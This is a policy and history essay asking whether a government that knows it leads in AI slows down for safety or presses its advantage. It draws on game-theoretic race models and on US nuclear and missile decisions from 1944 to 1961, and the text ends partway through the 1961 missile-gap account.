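# Does a confirmed national lead in AI lead to safety restraint or to pressing the advantage?

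## What a confirmed lead is, and what restraint and pressing the advantage look like

A technology race is a competition to be the first to build something powerful, such as an atomic bomb, a long-range missile or a very capable artificial intelligence (AI). When states compete, the one in front is the leader, the one behind is the laggard, and the distance between them is the lead. A leader that knows its position can use its lead to slow down and make the technology safer, or to get further ahead. American governments faced that choice with nuclear weapons and missiles during the Cold War. They face it again with AI, because American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable systems, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu follow some months behind.

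The choice matters because safety work slows development. Engineers who spend three months testing a system for dangerous behaviour can't use that time to build the next one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers of racing: the rival may win anyway, the race may set off a war, and people may lose control of the systems they build. A disaster caused by losing control would harm both the winner and the loser.

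Suppose that a few officials in Washington compare two documents. In the first, an American lab describes in confidence what its unreleased model can do, how it behaved in safety tests, and how much of the lab's research it now carries out. The second is an intelligence estimate of the best Chinese systems. The officials conclude that the United States is six months ahead. What will they do with the six months?

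One prediction is that a confirmed leader will become more careful. If the laggard cannot catch up within six months, the leader can spend three more months on testing without losing the race, so it no longer has a reason to cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the leader's safety rises with the size of its known lead. The rival prediction is that the leader will press its advantage. It could lose its lead by standing still, so it treats being six months ahead as a short time in which to widen the lead or use it.

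Two former presidential advisers gave similar estimates of the US lead but drew different lessons from it. In The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, puts the lead at about six months and warns against a race to the bottom on safety. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put it at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Much therefore depends on what a government wants from being ahead, not only on the size of its lead.

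### Safety, speed and enmity in a small example

In race models, the safety level, *s*, is the chance, from 0 to 1, that the winner's technology works without disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a state does not care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

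In this example, two states are exactly level, and each can be careful (*s* = 1) or cut corners (*s* = 0.85). The two values come from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which treats a pause as fully safe and racing as carrying a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The other assumptions are deliberately crude. If only one state cuts corners, it wins the race, and if both choose alike, each has an even chance of winning. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. Enmity is 0.5, so a rival's safe win is worth 0.5 to the loser.

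| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 0.75, B 0.75 | A 0.43, B 0.85 |
| **A cuts corners** | A 0.85, B 0.43 | A 0.64, B 0.64 |

If B is careful, A does better by cutting corners (0.85 against 0.75). If B cuts corners, A still does better by doing the same (0.64 against 0.43). The same is true for B, so in the Nash equilibrium both cut corners and each gets 0.64, although each would have got 0.75 if both had stayed careful. If enmity is lowered to 0.1, two careful states have no reason to start cutting corners, because each gets 0.95 and would get only 0.85 by cutting corners alone. Even then, a state that sees its rival already cutting corners does slightly better by following.

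If A's lead is so long that it wins even when A is careful and B is not, A gets 1 from being careful and 0.85 from cutting corners, so it is careful. This is the basic case for restraint. If the lead is short enough that a careful A would lose to a B that cuts corners, being careful gives B a reason to cut corners and overtake, which leaves A with 0.43. A gets 0.85 if it cuts corners too and stays in front, so it does, even when everybody accepts that it has the lead.

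An important assumption here is that the better performer always wins, whereas real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model luck with a parameter called decisiveness, *m*, which sets how likely a small advantage in performance is to win the race. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners on safety barely improves the chance of winning, and even the leader may well lose.

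The example also assumes that a state cares only about winning, not about the size of the victory. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus a rivalry coefficient times its rival's capability. Under that formula, an extra unit of capability adds as much security for a state far ahead as for one far behind. However long its lead, a state that slows down for safety therefore loses relative security for as long as its rival continues. Whether officials see AI as a race with a finishing line or as a balance of power without one probably matters more than a difference of a month or two in the estimate.

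### When a lead counts as confirmed

No single unit measures a lead in AI, so officials have to infer it. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists questions a government would need to answer about China: how good its models are, how many chips it can make or smuggle in, and whether it could obtain advanced models through espionage or open release. Officials can therefore judge a lead by when each side first reached the same level of capability, what resources each has for the next step, and how easily the side that is behind can copy the other.

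A lead is confirmed when policymakers accept that the evidence establishes it, though they can be wrong. The signs of confirmation are a written assessment that states the gap, agreement between independent sources (for instance, a laboratory's report and an intercepted message), and plans or budgets that officials justify by the assessment. Public boasting is weak evidence of confirmation because a president has reasons to claim a lead whether or not his intelligence services believe there is one.

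A leader can act on its lead only if it knows it is ahead. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argued on these grounds against keeping the state of the race secret, because a lead adds nothing to safety if the leader is unaware of it. Confidential reporting is one possible solution. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-played AI races, notes that laboratories have become far more secretive and that people with only public information probably have a flawed picture. It suggests mandatory transparency, if necessary only to government officials.

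### The signs of restraint and of pressing

Restraint means using a lead to slow down, to spend more on safety or to offer limits to the rival. It leaves traces:

- a cap, cut or delay in the work that produces capability, such as fewer weapons tests or less computing power for training;
- money, staff or computing time that moves to safety work;
- a proposal to the rival that would bind the leader as well.

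An offer to freeze both sides where they stand could be restraint or a way of pressing the advantage, because it preserves the lead. Pacing, the form of restraint most discussed in 2026, means holding capability growth to the rate at which safety work advances. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a version in which the leader races to a chosen distance above a safety threshold and then pauses until safety work or the rival catches up.

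Pressing the advantage means using a lead to widen it, lock it in or extract concessions. The corresponding traces are:

- budgets that grow or schedules that shorten after officials learn of the lead;
- measures that deny the rival the means to catch up, from export controls to sabotage;
- demands in negotiation that rest on the leader's superior position.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes an extreme form of pressing the advantage, in which a state with a large enough lead interferes with its adversaries' AI development and builds a decisive economic and eventually military advantage.

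These signs show a response to the lead only if the state's behaviour changes after it learns of the lead. A state that was already expanding its arsenal and carries on has not responded. The figures also don't show motive, since they look the same whether a government cuts a weapons programme to save money or out of caution.

A state can also do both at once, for example by funding safety research while it denies its rival advanced chips. This can be coherent because, as in the small example, a leader with a short margin cannot be careful without risking its lead, so it may try to lengthen the margin first. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence who also heads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, has argued along these lines. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026),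 and he added that being first would help the country deal with the risks. In a later interview he said that America must "lead and lead responsibly", as Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reported. A government that takes this position is pressing the advantage, whatever its reasons, if it keeps using the time it gains to build capability and never to test.

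The same act can be both restraint and pressing the advantage. Holding back a finished model gives a laboratory's safety testers more time, and it also deprives Chinese developers of a model to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that delaying a release is not pacing, because the laboratory can keep building in the meantime.

### Who knows about the lead

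Race models usually compare three cases. With no information, states know nobody's capability, not even their own. With private information, each knows only its own, and with public information, each knows both. The officials with their two documents are in a fourth case, one-sided information, because they know both capabilities and Beijing is unaware that they do.

If only the leader knows the size of its lead, it can use that lead without alarming the laggard. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme worked this way. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that its rivals did not race because they did not know how far behind they were. But a laggard that believes the race is close may cut corners to win a contest it has already lost. The leader also cannot count on keeping the secret. IAPS advises treating China as a competent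 intelligence power that watches American progress closely.

Once the rival also knows about the lead, its response depends on the size of the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but did not start a race they plainly could not win. A narrow gap encourages racing. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States sped up its own delayed programme and had a satellite in orbit within four months. Rendall and colleagues also note that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over a technology whose greatest powers are still theoretical, but they do not rule it out.

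The remaining situation is misperception, in which the rival wrongly believes otherwise. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile force to discourage the United States, but the Americans thought they were behind and built faster. The same mistake could easily be made with AI. In the week that Sullivan spoke of six months, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent. Both figures may be accurate, since one measures time and the other test scores. But a reader of the Chinese figure could easily conclude that the two countries are level, and in the example above, the states that cut corners were level.

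### Why a government may not act like a laboratory

Only the government can compare the laboratory's confidential report on its own model with secret intelligence on the rival, so the laboratory may never learn what the report helped to confirm.

A single American laboratory could not safely use the national lead to slow down, because its closest competitor is usually another American laboratory, perhaps a few weeks behind. If it pauses for three months, the country may keep its lead over China while the company loses its customers to a domestic rival. A government can slow all its laboratories together. It can also restrict exports, negotiate with Beijing or order sabotage, so it has more ways than a company both to show restraint and to press the advantage.

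Governments and companies also have different motives. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into discounting (a preference for gains now over gains later), the harm from a disaster that falls on others, and the contest with competitors. A government answers for its whole population, so it should weigh a disaster more heavily than a company does. But the contest is harsher for a state. A losing company forfeits revenue, while a losing state may face subordination, which is why *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes a separate term for the winner's advantage. In the terms of the example, a government probably starts with a higher enmity. The first difference favors restraint and the second favors racing, and the theory doesn't determine which is stronger.

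### Why months are not weapons

An AI lead measured in months is the time the laggard will need to reach the leader's current capability. The leader keeps it only by continuing to advance, and how much capability a six-month lead represents depends on how fast the whole field advances. A lead in weapons is more stable, because if one state has a thousand warheads and its rival has fifty, the difference remains until somebody builds or dismantles warheads.

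A lead measured in months is also harder to verify. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and existing tests of capability are imprecise. RAND analysts cited in Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) recall that states struggled to find out how far their rivals had got even with nuclear weapons, and expect software to be harder to track. Estimates can also change quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against copying might widen a gap of three to six months to nine.

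A lead in software can also vanish through theft. A country that copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, has the system itself if it has the computers to run it, whereas a country that steals a bomb design still faces years of construction. In the role-played races described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in every game.

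This fragility weakens the case for pressing the advantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the belief that America can stay ahead the "durable lead assumption" and argues that sacrificing safety for speed makes no sense without it. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a short-lived lead also leaves little time to spend on safety, and an official who expects to lose the lead may want to use it at once.

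The kind of danger differs too. Emery-Xu and colleagues separate races to build more weapons, where the main risks are war and waste, from races for a new technology, where development itself can cause a disaster. A leader in missiles can show restraint by building fewer of them, but a leader in AI has to build more slowly or more carefully, which shortens its lead. If the laggard keeps its pace, a leader six months ahead can pause for six months before the two are level. ChinaTalk disputes that assumption. It estimates that Chinese developers, now six to seven months behind, would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely, so a slower leader would also slow the laggard. If that is right, the time available for safety is longer than the lead.

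## 1944 to 1953: the first atomic lead and the hydrogen bomb decision

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb with British help, grew out of fear that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 American officials had learned from captured papers that Germany was years behind. This was the first time they had found out that they were ahead in a race for a decisive weapon. The United States then held a monopoly until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb well before American intelligence expected it.

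### Late 1944: Germany has no bomb

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was making no real progress toward an atomic bomb. It could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of the large plants that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely but could not treat the matter as settled. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was still telling members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with Germany. By June he spoke of the race in the past tense.

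Firmer evidence came from Alsos, a mission of scientists and intelligence officers that followed the Allied armies across Europe. According to HistoryNet, its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg in November 1944. He learned that the Germans had not begun to separate uranium-235, the form of uranium that can fuel a bomb, and had never achieved a chain reaction in a reactor. They were roughly where the Americans had been in 1940.

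Few people heard about this at first. In a comment on Wellerstein's 2012 blog post *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Stan Norris, who has written about Groves's career, argues that the general accepted the finding around the start of December. Norris adds that Groves tried to limit the news so that the scientists would keep working. So a handful of officials had confirmation of the lead, while most of the people building the bomb could still believe they were racing Hitler.

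The project continued at full speed. The clearest record of officials discussing what Germany's defeat would mean for it dates from 27 March 1945, when Groves spoke with the undersecretary of war. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes his note of the conversation. Asked whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb, Groves replied that flinching would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat "would remove the race element" but that the project would still need to go ahead.

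Officials gave two main reasons. One was the war with Japan, which the bomb might shorten. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (April 1945) stated that Japan had always been the expected target. The minutes of a May 1943 planning meeting give this some support, since those present favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. The other reason was the investment already made. The project had spent almost 1.5 billion dollars by the end of March 1945. Groves wrote in his memoir, as quoted by the blog Isegoria, that the government became more committed to using the bomb as the money and effort mounted.

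Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, drew the opposite conclusion. He had joined to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled that he had no reason to stay once he knew the Germans had abandoned their project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He also remembered Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

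Rotblat said the most common reason other scientists gave for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most were content to let other people decide how their work was used. They had little chance to hear his own argument for leaving, because security officials made him agree to give a personal reason. The New York Review of Books reports that they threatened him with arrest if he told his colleagues the truth.

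Rotblat's departure is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Wellerstein, Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues that officials partly pushed him out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over foreign scientists, and Rotblat had refused to take British nationality. Norris points out that Rotblat stayed for eight months after the dinner with Groves, so the news about Germany was probably the stronger cause. Rotblat himself told the National Security Archive that he had doubted the German threat from his first weeks at Los Alamos but kept working in case the Germans found a shortcut.

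Albert Einstein, whose 1939 letter to President Roosevelt helped start the American effort, later told Newsweek that he "would have done nothing" if he had known the Germans would fail. The American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project* presents the remark as a sign of his regret. He was imagining that he had known of the lead before the programme existed, when stopping would have meant giving up nothing. By the time Goudsmit confirmed the lead, the factories had been built and the government had found other uses for the bomb.

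The project also went ahead despite a fear about the technology itself. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the bomb, worried that an explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere or the hydrogen in the oceans, ending complex life on Earth. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), recounts that physicists later found flaws in his calculations but went on worrying until the first test, in July 1945. The paper attributes the willingness to build the bomb partly to fear of Germany, but that fear can't explain the timing of the test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier. Groves's April memorandum tied the date to when there would be enough plutonium. If the Americans had taken another half-year to check the calculations, no rival could have overtaken them, though the war with Japan would have continued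 in the meantime.

The lead over Germany produced neither restraint nor acceleration. The programme had begun as insurance against a German bomb, but by the time Germany dropped out, officials already had Japan as a target and were thinking about competition with the Soviet Union. The case would be a cleaner test if the bomb's only use had been to deter Germany.

### 1945 to 1949: what to do with a monopoly

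Within two weeks of taking office on 12 April 1945, President Truman heard two lines of advice. Groves wrote in a memorandum that the United States must keep its lead in atomic energy. He described how the Americans and British were buying up the world's uranium through a joint trust with $25 million and an agreement that gave them control of certain ores in the Belgian Congo for ten years. This was a clear case of pressing the advantage, since a rival without ore could not build a bomb.

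Stimson was more troubled. In *Stimson Memo of Discussion with Truman* (1945), he warned that controlling the weapon would require inspection rights that nobody had ever contemplated, and that whether to share it would become a primary question of foreign policy. He also thought that the United States' lead in the weapon gave it a moral responsibility for any disaster that followed. In September 1945, shortly before he retired, he proposed approaching Moscow directly, which divided the cabinet.

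The advisers disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. Groves spoke of up to twenty years, while many scientists expected three to five. Expecting a short monopoly did not necessarily make people cautious. Arthur Compton, who directed the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, wrote in 1946 that the monopoly was "short-lived" and concluded that America had to work quickly to set up a world police force armed with atomic bombs. Einstein, by contrast, wanted to give the monopoly away. In Time's *Einstein on Politics* he proposed that the United States and Britain invite the Soviet Union to write the first draft of a constitution for a world government, because the Soviets did not have the secret of the bomb.

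### The Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans

The official offer of international control began with a report published in March 1946 under the names of Dean Acheson, then undersecretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who later became the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, supplied much of the reasoning. The report argued that inspecting national facilities could not reliably prevent evasion, because the same mines and plants serve both power stations and bombs. It therefore proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and spread the plants among countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, the others would know and have time to respond. The United States would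 hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added automatic punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. America would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban first, with all existing weapons destroyed within three months. That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

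There is a good case that this was restraint. Truman offered to give up the bomb without military pressure, since no other country had one, and the authority would have owned American plants as well as Soviet ones. The United States also had a genuine reason to insist on control before disarmament. If it had destroyed its weapons on Gromyko's timetable, it could not have known whether Soviet laboratories had stopped.

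The other reading rests on what each side would have held if the plan had broken down halfway. By then the Soviets would have opened their territory to surveys and put their mines under foreign management. The Americans would still have had their bombs and known how to make more. A majority friendly to Washington would have decided on any punishment. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that America should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm against it. That same month, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

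The Baruch Plan would have restrained the United States only in its final stage, and every earlier stage would have preserved the American lead. If Washington had valued the final stage most, it could have offered a concession earlier, such as halting bomb production during the talks, but it made no such offer. An offer probably wouldn't have changed the result, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and his spies had already supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb.

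### The stockpile and preventive war

For the first two years of its monopoly, the United States had few atomic bombs. The American stockpile figures below are totals the Defense Department has declassified, and the Soviet figures are estimates by researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American advocacy group.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
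| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |

The early numbers in the table are low because many scientists went home after the war and the plutonium reactors developed faults, not because the United States was content with its lead. Output rose sharply after tests in 1948 proved designs that needed less material. Whether the lead then shrank or grew depends on the measure. The Soviet test cut it from a supposed eight years to four, but the American lead in warheads kept growing, from 169 in 1949 to more than 1,000 in 1953.

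Several Americans proposed using the atomic monopoly before it ended. In January 1946 Groves wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be ready to start a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned his speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, who had told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week. Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

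Truman's officials had practical as well as moral reasons for not attacking the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Red Army from advancing into Western Europe. NSC-68, the strategy paper that Truman's advisers completed in April 1950, rejected a surprise attack because Americans would find it repugnant and because it probably would not end the conflict. It's therefore hard to credit the refusal to attack to restraint alone, since the moral objection would have faced a harder test if the 1948 stockpile had been twenty times larger.

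### 1949 to 1950: the Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan towards Alaska picked up radioactive dust from a Soviet atomic test held five days earlier. Truman announced the discovery on 23 September. The Central Intelligence Agency had named mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. It had underestimated the Soviet Union, whereas the missile gap a few years later was based on overestimates.

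He had to decide whether to answer with the "Super", a hydrogen bomb in which an ordinary atomic bomb would set off the fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The AEC asked for advice from its panel of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, which met on 29 and 30 October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing the weapon within five years at better than even. The size of the explosion would be limited only by how large a bomb a plane or ship could carry. None of the eight members present supported an all-out effort to build it.

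Six of them, the majority, wrote that a super bomb might become a weapon of genocide and should never be produced. They also argued that because the United States already led in atomic bombs, retaliation with its large stock "would be comparably effective" if the Soviets built a super bomb and used it. They thought building one would not deter the Soviets from doing the same, so the United States would lose little by abstaining and might set an example.

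The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the renunciation to be mutual and suggested inviting all nations to pledge not to develop such weapons. The pledge would need no inspectors, because no country could rely on a hydrogen bomb without a full test, and instruments would probably detect the test, as the weather plane had just shown. They too relied on the atomic stockpile for retaliation if somebody cheated. But a cheater could do all the preparatory work unseen, and so be years ahead by the time its first test was detected.

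The same report recommended urgent studies of how to expand the production of bomb fuel and more effort on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so the committee was not asking the country to stop competing. Its members wanted to forgo the hydrogen bomb and felt able to because America was already so strong in atomic weapons.

The AEC's commissioners split three to two, with Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommending against developing the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), a memorandum to Truman, records that all five accepted that the Soviets could probably build a Super about as quickly as the Americans, and that by 1956 it might not add much to the area America could destroy in retaliation. Smyth noted that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. He considered the Baruch Plan "outmoded" now that the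 Soviets had a bomb, and wanted new negotiations.

Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, the other two commissioners, recommended approaching Moscow secretly and developing the hydrogen bomb if that failed. Dean argued that renouncing the bomb publicly would grant the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and shake the confidence of America's allies in Europe. He also argued that a single bomb able to obliterate Moscow might deter a war. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss answered the moral objection by noting that people had also called the first atomic bomb a weapon of unprecedented destruction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one would be intolerable.

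The two sides largely agreed on the facts about the stockpile but disagreed about the purpose of a lead. Oppenheimer's committee thought the ability to retaliate was enough and that more power added little after that. Dean and the Joint Chiefs looked at American power relative to the Soviet Union's, which could decline even if the American arsenal stayed the same. Their view was also easier to defend under uncertainty, because nobody in Washington knew how far the Soviets had got with fusion. The United States had a confirmed lead in atomic bombs but not in hydrogen bombs.

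Truman asked Lilienthal, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson and Acheson, now secretary of state, to advise him. They met him on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, was told that they could, and decided to proceed. In a public statement that day, he directed the AEC to continue work on all forms of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb. He had not tried Fermi and Rabi's pledge or Dean's secret approach.

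The decision looks like a response to a shrinking lead, because the commission dated its review to the discovery of the Soviet explosion. Nine months later Dean, who had become the AEC's chairman, was still confident that America was well ahead in atomic weapons, according to the newspaper report *U.S. Has Not Yet Produced the Hydrogen Bomb*. He was also unsure whether the hydrogen bomb would work. Officials were thus pressing ahead while they believed they had a lead, though they had become less confident that it would last.

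In 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, largely because he thought a Soviet bomb inevitable, as Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* explains. The United States exploded its first full hydrogen device in November 1952, with a force of about ten megatons. In August 1953, the Soviets tested a smaller bomb, of about 400 kilotons, that used some fusion.

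Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on the American programme, later judged in Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. The test results give his view some support, since the Soviet bomb of 1953 was weaker than a 500-kiloton bomb without fusion fuel that America had exploded the previous November. But American restraint might not have stopped the Soviet programme, because both countries began high-priority work on the hydrogen bomb at about the same time, in late 1949 and early 1950. The Americans took 33 months from Truman's decision to their first full device. If they had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then worked at the same speed, they would have succeeded in about May 1956, roughly six months after the Soviets tested a true multi-stage hydrogen bomb. They would have been behind in hydrogen bombs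 for those six months, but with well over a thousand atomic bombs in reserve.

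## 1955 to 1967: the bomber gap, the missile gap and the American build-up

Between 1955 and 1961 many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking them, first in long-range bombers and then in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States in about half an hour. A few officials learned the truth from secret photographs and reports, while newspapers and opposition politicians kept warning of a dangerous lag. Those officials were in much the same position as a government that learns from confidential laboratory reports that it leads in AI.

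### The bomber gap

At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, Western observers counted more Bison heavy bombers than they expected, probably because the pilots circled back and flew past the stands again. American analysts took the count as a sign of mass production and forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred heavy bombers by about 1960. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, held hearings on the danger in 1956. Congress then voted roughly $900 million more for the Air Force than President Eisenhower wanted.

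The evidence against the forecast came from the U-2, a spy plane that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) flew above the reach of Soviet fighters. On its first flights over the Soviet Union, in July 1956, it photographed nine bomber bases, and analysts found no Bisons at any of them. The Soviet heavy bomber force never reached 200 aircraft in these years.

Eisenhower now had grounds for resisting larger programmes, but he could not cite them in public, because publishing the pictures would have revealed the flights, which violated Soviet airspace. He could only say that the country had enough, which sounded complacent to anyone who had read the forecasts. The American bomber force kept growing, to about 600 heavy bombers by 1961.

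### Sputnik and the missile estimates

On 26 August 1957 Moscow announced that it had tested an ICBM, and on 4 October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The United States had no defence against a missile in flight. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and declassified documents, that Washington started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. In November a committee under the lawyer H. Rowan Gaither urged Eisenhower to build far more missiles and a national system of fallout shelters, costing roughly $44 billion over five years. He turned down most of it. The Washington Post described the secret report in December, but the public did not learn why Eisenhower doubted the committee's alarm.

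For the next three years nobody in Washington saw a deployed Soviet ICBM, so analysts reasoned from test flights and factory space. In the estimate they completed in February 1960, the low forecast matched the output of one missile plant and the high forecast matched the output of two.

In August 1959 a panel of missile experts noticed that the Soviets were testing slowly. It had expected 20 to 30 tests since its last meeting but counted only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was deliberate, not a crash effort, but still assumed that the Soviets would deploy large numbers of the missile they were testing. That assumption was the main error. American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few of their first ICBM, the SS-6, and wait for a smaller successor. The SS-6 needed enormous support facilities, and its super-cold fuel could not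 stay in the missile for long.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he claimed that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June treated the claim as fact.

The forecasts also matched the agencies' budget interests. In August 1960 the Air Force, which would operate America's land-based missiles, predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The CIA's director favored 400. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, predicted 200 and came closest. The agencies attached 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate.

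Some analysts noticed that evidence of a large Soviet missile force was missing. Roland Inlow of the CIA estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen any sign of them. In April 1960 a working group finished checking about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. The Air Force answered, correctly, that spy planes had not yet covered most of the Soviet Union. To show that a missile force did not exist, analysts needed pictures of every place where it might be.

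Eisenhower stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the missile gap controversy, partly because the Soviets protested and partly because he hoped for an arms agreement. His caution towards Moscow meant that he took longer to learn how far ahead the United States was. He let the flights resume under political pressure, and they ended for good when the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers on 1 May 1960.

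In January 1960 Senator Lyndon Johnson asked Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, why the official view of Soviet missile strength had become less alarming. A year earlier the defence secretary had said that the Soviets could soon have three missiles for each American one. His successor now denied that there was a gap, explaining that analysts had begun to estimate what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. The new method was better, but in an election year it looked to Democrats like a politically convenient change.

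John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his campaign for president. According to *Missile gap*, an encyclopedia article, he continued to do so after Eisenhower arranged secret briefings for him and Johnson in July 1960. Eisenhower rightly doubted the gap, but he had little evidence and did not yet have a confirmed lead in missiles. The article therefore goes too far when it says he knew conclusively that Kennedy was wrong. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a top-secret memorandum, records that in 1960 the CIA expected the Soviets to have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. If Kennedy had asked Dulles, the CIA director, for a number that July, he would probably have heard one that supported his speeches.

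### Satellites, a spy and the estimate of September 1961

In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his British and American handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was bluffing. He added that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because the state directed the whole economy.

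Kennedy took office in January 1961 and made Robert McNamara his defence secretary, with Roswell Gilpatric as deputy. Gilpatric later told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March they had concluded that the missile gap was "in our favor" on every measure. McNamara told reporters the same at a background briefing, which embarrassed the White House. Time covered the episode in *The Missile Gap Flap*.

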